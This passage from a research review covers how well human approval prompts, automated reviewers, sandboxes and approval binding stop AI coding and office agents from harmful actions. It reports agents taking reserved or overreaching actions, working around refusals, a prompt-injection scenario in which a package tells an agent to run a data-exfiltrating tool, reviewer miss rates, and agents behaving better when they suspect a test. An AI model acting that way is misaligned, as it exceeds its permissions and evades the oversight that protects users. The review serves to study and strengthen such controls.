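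No real product has this combination of rates, so 11.5% isn't an estimate for any product. One rate comes from a browsing agent that decides for itself when to ask, another comes from people using a coding agent with an enforced gate, and the third doesn't come from an agent. The calculation is more useful for showing that how often people refuse harmful requests matters most. If they refused half of them, the share would rise to 42%. It would rise only to 12.6% if the agent always asked, and to 12.4% if a refusal always held.

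The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- The prompt describes the action accurately. The testers saw obviously dangerous commands, so the 13.6% may be too high for a misleading prompt.
- The harm would happen without the prompt. If the agent would have dropped the action by itself, the refusal prevented nothing.
- An approved action always goes ahead. In the example it did so only 92% of the time. Replacing 0.93 with the answer effect of 0.85 lowers the share prevented by refusals to 10.5%.
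- All three rates apply to the same harmful actions. The actions an agent fails to ask about could be ones that people would easily have recognized as dangerous, or ones that would have fooled them.
- The prompt doesn't change how the agent works or which tasks people give it.

A randomized comparison of work with and without the prompt would need none of these assumptions. It could measure what Sawarni and colleagues call policy gain, which is the difference in average outcome between, say, reviewing every proposed cancellation and reviewing nothing. They warn that adding up the effects of single reviews won't generally give the policy gain, because each review can change what the agent does later and which calls it proposes.

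Such a trial would have to be enormous if it relied on accidents that occur naturally. If one task in 1,000 ended in harm and prompts prevented 11.5% of those harms, researchers would need about 1.1 million tasks in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It therefore makes sense to plant dangerous requests, as Anthropic did, or to measure the parts separately.

### How existing benchmarks handle the answer

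Xu's benchmark, MasDrift, measures whether agents respect limits, but it doesn't test how they respond when a person refuses. Each of its 600 office tasks requires some preparation and reserves other actions for the user's approval. For example, agents may draft a batch of vendor payments but not issue it. A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, compared with 11.7% when supervising agents delegated the work to other agents. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the request being restated on its way from the user to the agent that acts.

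The researchers then added a monitor that checks each tool call against the original request and allows it, denies it or requires confirmation. There was no user, so in the main runs the software approved every confirmation request. The scoring counts the demand for confirmation as a successful interception and separately reports any action that follows. This is a reasonable way to test whether the monitor recognizes reserved actions, but it doesn't show what a refusal would achieve.

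To simulate a user who refuses, the researchers marked as blocked every call in the finished records that had needed confirmation, left all other steps unchanged, and recalculated the scores. Across six sets of models, the share of tasks with a reserved action fell from 0.4–5.2% to at most 0.1%.

That fall is largely built into the method, since a call relabeled as blocked can't count as one that ran. The agents never found out about the refusals, so they had no chance to stop, ask again or try something else. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard the edited completion rates as a lower bound because a real agent might find a permitted way to finish. The rate of reserved actions is probably a best case, because a real agent might also find a forbidden way to finish that the monitor lets through.

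BLINDSPOT comes closer to a branch test. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send a confidential report to an outside consultant and claims that management has approved it. The benchmark can restore the conversation and saved state from just before the agent shares the file, then substitute a different step, such as requesting a valid approval. The branches start from the same point, but they vary the agent's action rather than the person's answer. Some branches run in full, while for others the software only estimates the outcome. The paper describes this method but gives no overall results from it.

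BLINDSPOT also pairs some forbidden requests with a permitted twin, such as sending the same report to an authorized colleague. Claude Opus 4.6 took the forbidden action in 4% of runs and completed 74% of the permitted twins, while GPT-5.6 Sol took the forbidden action in 2% and completed 95% of the twins. A branch test likewise needs its "yes" branch, because an agent that never acts will obey every refusal.

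*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and the best of 17 models got 59.5% of pairs right. Asking for clarification counts as holding back, but the run ends with that question, so an agent that would have ignored the reply scores as well as one that would have followed it.

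### Replays with one change

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) includes the rerun that MasDrift's edited records leave out. It took an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, deleted one document the agent had read, and reran the agent from that step, keeping all earlier steps unchanged. Repeating this for every document the agent read while answering 1,000 questions produced 23,322 comparisons.

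In one case the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early document gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The document couldn't answer the question on its own, but without it the agent never learned whose party to look up. Across all the comparisons, a document's usefulness on its own had almost no correlation with its effect on the run (−0.026). About 36% of the documents looked useless by themselves but helped the agent. Similarly, a user's "no" may look decisive in a transcript without having changed anything.

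Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used identical hardware, but they acknowledge that this doesn't make a model fully predictable. Some of the 36% could therefore be due to chance, and reruns with nothing deleted would measure how much.

Replays also become hard to compare step by step. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried to build matched pairs of runs on live websites by removing the action an agent had chosen. After one step, the two runs had diverged too far to compare the model's internal computations. A branch test can still work because it compares where the runs end up, but it would make little sense to compare the agent's behavior at step 12 of each branch.

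### Unrealistic users and agents that notice the test

Researchers who need thousands of answers usually write them in advance or have a language model play the user. PersonaCUABench's simulated users often invented details, and other simulated users are too helpful.

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones. In its benchmark, Ask2Decide, an agent makes a plan, such as a day's delivery routes, while an operator knows facts that are missing from the records, for example that one driver must be back by 10:00. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated operator.

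The agent's first plan was unworkable more often with the simulated operator (48.5% of runs) than with people (32.9%). After corrections, the rate was slightly lower with the simulated operator (6.1%) than with people (7.6%). Tang and colleagues then built a simulator that matches the human replies more closely.

Real refusals are probably just as incomplete. A simulated user might type "No, please keep the drafts where they are, because I still need them", whereas bretonium typed "no". If agents follow the longer version more reliably, a test that uses only simulated refusals will underestimate *w*. Researchers could avoid this by copying the wording of refusals from real sessions. They can't get *d* from a simulator, because *d* depends on how attentive people are.

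The agent may also recognize that it is being tested and behave better than usual. This would probably lower the rate of action after a no more than after a yes, so a branch test would exaggerate the effect of the answer. Starting both branches from the same saved point doesn't remove the bias, because the agent could become suspicious in both. Starting from real coding sessions, as Lim and Neo did, seems to reduce the risk, although a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

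### Has anyone flipped the answer at scale?

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published trial, reported in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*. They prepared 100 moments in simulated retail conversations at which an action, such as cancelling an order, needed a decision. Three models each continued from every moment twice, once after an approval and once after a rejection. The software would have run a rejected action if the model had requested it, so the test measured the model's behavior rather than the effect of a software block.

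| Model | Approved actions completed | Rejected actions carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Overall, the answer effect was 97.7 points. With 100 rejections per model, the true rate of disobedience could be as high as 3.7% for any one model. In most of the seven cases where an approved action wasn't completed, the agent asked again, sometimes with a reason. In one case, it had found a price difference that the customer hadn't yet agreed to.

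The surrounding software did worse than the models. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded approvals but failed to resume some of the approved steps after a pause, so half of the 672 approved actions never happened. Because it also blocked all 672 rejected actions, its answer effect was 50 points.

Deng and colleagues tested 59 publicly shared workflows with an approval step in n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, and four (6.8%) went ahead after a rejection. Three of those never checked the answer before they sent a customer a reply, queued a video or published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path and then recorded the status as "Approved". Someone who saw the approval step in any of these four designs could easily have believed that it worked.

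In another test, set in a simulated bank running on a different agent framework, Agno, the user approved one transfer, then withdrew that approval and approved a different transfer. The first transfer still went through in all four such runs for each model, because the software acted on the old approval before it processed the new message.

These experiments reverse the answer hundreds of times, but researchers supplied the answers. No published trial appears to have taken the answers people gave their own agents and tested the opposite ones. Such a trial could let people work in a protected copy of their files, then rerun each request with the answer reversed. The refused requests would be the most useful, because a real "no" often concerns something the agent has strong reasons to do, such as removing a file that is blocking its task. A cancelled retail order may be much easier for an agent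 to accept.

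## Which changes make approval work better?

A confirmation prompt prevents harm only if the agent asks in time, the prompt shows what will happen, the person refuses, and the action then stays blocked. Refusal seems to be the weakest of these steps, since Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Screens that show consequences can help people recognize a bad request, and number matching stops reflexive approval of logins. Developers can also change when the harness asks, how often it asks, and who answers.

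Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents and 21 research proposals, and found that the commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users can't inspect or control. Rules written in advance seem to offer an alternative, because the user decides once and the software applies the decision many times.

### Rules that users write themselves

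*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested user-written permission rules with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands, during which the assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were part of tasks the user had assigned, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was traveling.

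One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a language model decided beforehand which actions could run without a prompt. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approve each action | Automatic review | User-written rules |
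|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the assigned actions go ahead.

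Under automatic review, the model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, so people made those decisions too. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well an automatic reviewer stops overreach by itself.

The rules did badly mainly because people used them to postpone decisions. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules triggered prompts for 199 overreach actions, and people approved 133 of them. Those made up most of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

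None of the assigned tasks required private information, so a "never" rule for it wouldn't have stopped the assistant from completing any of them. Participants couldn't know that when they wrote their rules, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When prompted, 17 of those 23 let the assistant read private messages.

It is less clear why the rules group approved so many of its prompts. Part of the reason must be that people who had written "never" didn't see a prompt, which left the more permissive people to answer. But that can't explain the whole gap, because the rules group let 60% of all its overreach actions run, prompted or not, compared with 40% for the group that approved each action.

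Yan also added people to the rules group later without random assignment. But the gap between writing rules and approving each action was larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 participants from the randomized stage, though only 16 of them had written rules. Yan didn't test why, but writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, much as answering an assistant's questions made people readier to accept its recommendations in Zheng's experiment.

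Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and 30 of the 34 people asked to approve each action allowed it, presumably because it seemed helpful. Without that call, the approval rates for overreach prompts are 32%, 40% and 61%, which is the same pattern. But the money and messages weren't real, and people might be more careful with their own.

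The rules also saved less effort than you would expect from the number of prompts. Including the time spent writing the rules, the rules group took an estimated 12.9 seconds less than the group that approved each action, with an interval from 46.3 seconds less to 20.6 seconds more. The saving should grow over weeks of use, since people write the rules only once.

A "never" rule helps with two of the four conditions. The person doesn't have to refuse, and the block still applies if the agent tries another tool in the same category. An "ask" rule guarantees only that a prompt will appear, and neither rule improves what the prompt shows. A "never" rule depends on software correctly identifying what each tool does. In a separate test of a model that sorted tools by their descriptions, simulated "never" rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and blocked 4% that they shouldn't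 have.

Yan suggests that software could watch for repeated answers and propose narrower rules, such as always allowing messages to one particular person. That might persuade more people to commit to a decision, though nobody in the study tried it.

### Checking partway through a task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculated the best moments for a person to check an agent's work on a long task. They assumed that one mistake spoils every later step, as when an agent builds a travel plan around the wrong date. Frequent checks waste the person's time, but a late check leaves more work to redo.

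One of their tasks was online shopping, with eight steps of 20 seconds each. If the agent has an 87.5% chance of getting each step right, it gets all eight right only about 34% of the time (0.875⁸). If it gets the first step wrong and the person checks only at the end, the agent does all eight steps twice, which takes 320 seconds. With a check after step four, it repeats only the first four steps before doing the last four, which takes 240 seconds in total. The extra check is worth adding if it takes less time than it saves on average.

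Zhou and colleagues' model works backward from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time. For each possible next check, it adds up the time to look at the result, find any mistake, redo the spoiled steps and finish the task, weighting these times by the chance that the first mistake falls at each step.

Forty-eight people tried the schedules with a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 228.9 seconds with the scheduled checks and 264.7 seconds with only a final check, a saving of 13.54%. The scheduled checks saved about 29% when the mistake came early, but made tasks 4.5% slower when it came late. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the scheduled checks.

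The experiment didn't measure safety. Most participants agreed that the checks helped prevent harmful errors, but that was their opinion, and the mistakes were things like taking a tomato instead of an onion. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, so participants had far more reason to look carefully than someone approving routine commands. Zhou and colleagues also compared their schedule with a single check at the end, so the result doesn't show that the schedule works better than approving every step.

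A more basic limit is that these checks come after the agent has acted, so a check after step four can't unsend an email the agent sent at step three. Zhou and colleagues leave such harms to future work and propose mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

The schedule involves people earlier and gives them less to review each time (the average check took 38% less time), so it may help them understand what they are approving. The study does not show whether they would refuse a harmful action, and scheduling does not ensure that the agent obeys a refusal.

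### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

If people don't read prompts carefully, a developer can have a model decide which actions to approve. In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness first allows actions from a built-in list of those that can't change anything, such as reading files, and actions that the user's own rules permit. It ignores rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one that allows every `python` command. File edits inside the project also run without review, because version control can usually reverse them. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewing model.

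The model first quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, with instructions to lean toward blocking. If it flags the action, it then reasons through the case. In Anthropic's March tests, this second step cut wrong blocks from 8.5% of ordinary tool calls to the 0.4% reported earlier. But it also cleared some actions that the first step had rightly flagged, so the share of real overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

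The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so the agent can't argue it into approving an action. When the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer can judge the script's contents because they appeared in an earlier tool call. It presumably can't judge the contents of a Makefile that existed before the session, so it may learn no more from `make clean` than a person would. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some extra facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

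After repeated blocks, the session returns to manual approval, or the harness ends the run if there is no one to ask. People who return to manual approval this way have reason to take the next prompts seriously, since the reviewer has just flagged several of the agent's requests as dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many bad actions people catch at that point.

Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

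### Is there less harm under automatic review?

The 89% catch rate came from planted commands. To study real use, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

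This comparison wasn't randomized. Auto mode was still optional, so the two groups may have differed in experience and in the work they gave the agent. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and anyone who followed similar advice would have put their riskiest work in the manual group. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, because people use auto mode for longer tasks, which give an agent more chances to do damage.

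The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions and ten of them ended in serious harm. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't check this. The result is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it's much weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands.

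Outside firms tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. One of them, the AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve auto mode's reviewer, whose miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

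Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The reviewer can account for little of that result, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models even with permission checks turned off.

Willison, who had objected that auto mode would still miss 11% of dangerous commands, describes an attack it might not stop. A software package includes instructions for the agent to download some model files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious and sends the user's data to the attacker. The command looks like ordinary setup, so a reviewer would have little reason to block it. Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

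Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand can be consistent with its finding that people miss most of the dangerous commands they are shown, because its testers were answering dozens of routine prompts. Research on repeated warnings gives reason to expect better judgment from someone who reviews three important changes a week, although Anthropic's experiment didn't include anyone like that.

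### OpenAI's reviewer

Codex has a similar feature, which OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". It changes who answers a request to go beyond the sandbox but doesn't enlarge the sandbox. This reviewer sees tool results and the agent's visible messages and can look up missing facts, so it has more evidence than Anthropic's reviewer. However, attackers can also reach it with planted text.

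Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect on interruptions with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied seven. After four of those denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

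In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer refused 99.3% of artificial prompt injection cases and 90.3% of the overeager actions mentioned earlier. In its two accounts, OpenAI neither compares the reviewer with people judging the same commands nor reports how often real sessions ended in harm. The closest to an outside measurement is the Trajectory Labs test, in which attacks against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. By that measure, Auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out.

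The largest gain from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automated reviewers is that they replace an inattentive person, and they are available at any hour. They also make an agent less likely to get around a refusal, because a workaround that needs approval is reviewed too. OpenAI's Codex instructs the agent not to seek the same result indirectly, and interrupts it after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. But OpenAI's reviewer doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox, and Anthropic's doesn't check edits inside the project. Neither reviewer makes a command's effects clearer, so both have to judge it by the effects they can infer.

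### Changes that can be undone

A harness doesn't need to ask about an action that can't do lasting damage. In OpenAI's example, the sandbox made review unnecessary for about 93% of actions. But Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in their collection in which a sandbox had blocked legitimate work or failed to protect the files inside it. When a sandbox blocks a test or a build, many harnesses offer to rerun the command outside it. This brings back the prompt and gives people a reason to turn the protection off.

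Zhong and colleagues built an alternative called YoloFS, which sits between the agent and the computer's files and keeps every change in a separate holding area. The agent sees its changes as though they were real, but the original files stay unchanged until the user accepts the changes. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to the earlier state and try another way. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes.

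Undoing a change doesn't help with a leaked secret, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files. In the earlier `cargo build` example, the prompt would name the SSH key instead of the build command. A refusal applies to the file, so the agent can't get around it by using a different program.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. One "formatter", for example, deleted documentation and rewrote source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the 11 projects. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three it accepted the changes as normal, but they stayed in the holding area, where the user could still reject them. In one of these, a script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took to be part of publishing the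 program.

In those three cases, the method still depends on the user to check the changes before accepting them. The original files were safe in all 11 projects, but no real users reviewed the changes, and someone who accepts everything out of habit would have lost files in all three cases. That person would still have done much better than with ordinary prompts, because the agent had already caught the other eight.

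On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 permission requests per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and completed 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. Codex, with its sandbox, also averaged 0.4 requests and completed every task. The request counts exclude the final review that YoloFS adds. One list of changed files is presumably easier to judge than a series of commands, but the study didn't measure how long the review takes or how much people miss.

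Staging improves what the person sees more than any other change described here, because it shows what a command did to the files instead of predicting it. It also makes a refusal useful even after the command has run. It doesn't make people more attentive during the final review, and it covers only files. Emails, payments and changes to online databases take effect immediately, so they still need approval beforehand.

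### Approval for one exact action

Even a careful approval can become dangerous if the facts change before the agent acts. Suppose a user sets a limit of $100 and approves a flight at $80, but the fare rises to $120 before the agent books it. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that ties each approval to the exact action and the facts behind it. In this example, the new fare cancels the permission to book, and the software asks the user whether to raise the limit.

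The software cancels only the approvals that a change affects. If the agent is booking for two passengers and the user changes one passenger's date, the approval for the other remains valid. The software also asks separately about consequences that the user may not have noticed. For example, paying for a $348 flight with a $500 nonrefundable certificate would waste $152, so the software asks the user to approve that loss as well as the payment. Immediately before the action runs, the software checks again that nothing has changed, then marks the approval as used.

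The researchers tried this with three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, with another model playing the customer. Without the software, the agents made at least one unsafe change (one that broke the rules or lacked permission) in 75 of 492 runs (15%). With it, they did so in eight (1.6%). In all six combinations of model and setting, the agents completed about as many tasks with the software as without it, or more. When the researchers removed the separate question about consequences, airline runs with an unsafe change rose from six to 18.

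They also built a test in which permissions or facts changed after an approval. Software that kept relying on the old approval allowed unsafe actions in 702 cases. Requesting every approval again after each change prevented all of them but required many more questions. With a limit of four answers per case, this approach completed 25% of cases safely, compared with 91.7% when the software asked only about what had changed. The difference should matter even more with people, who may stop reading the questions long before the last one.

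Codex already uses a simple form of this idea. If a user overrides one of Auto-review's denials, the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still deny it.

Binding mainly helps keep an answer attached to the right request. It would address the failure in Deng's simulated bank, where a transfer went through after the user had withdrawn approval. It also makes workarounds harder, because a different action needs its own permission, and the question about consequences gives the person better information. But Wang and colleagues rely on developers to describe correctly what each tool does and which facts matter. That is easier for an airline's booking system than for a shell that can run any program. They also used simulated customers, so they didn't test whether a real person would notice the $152 before pressing yes.
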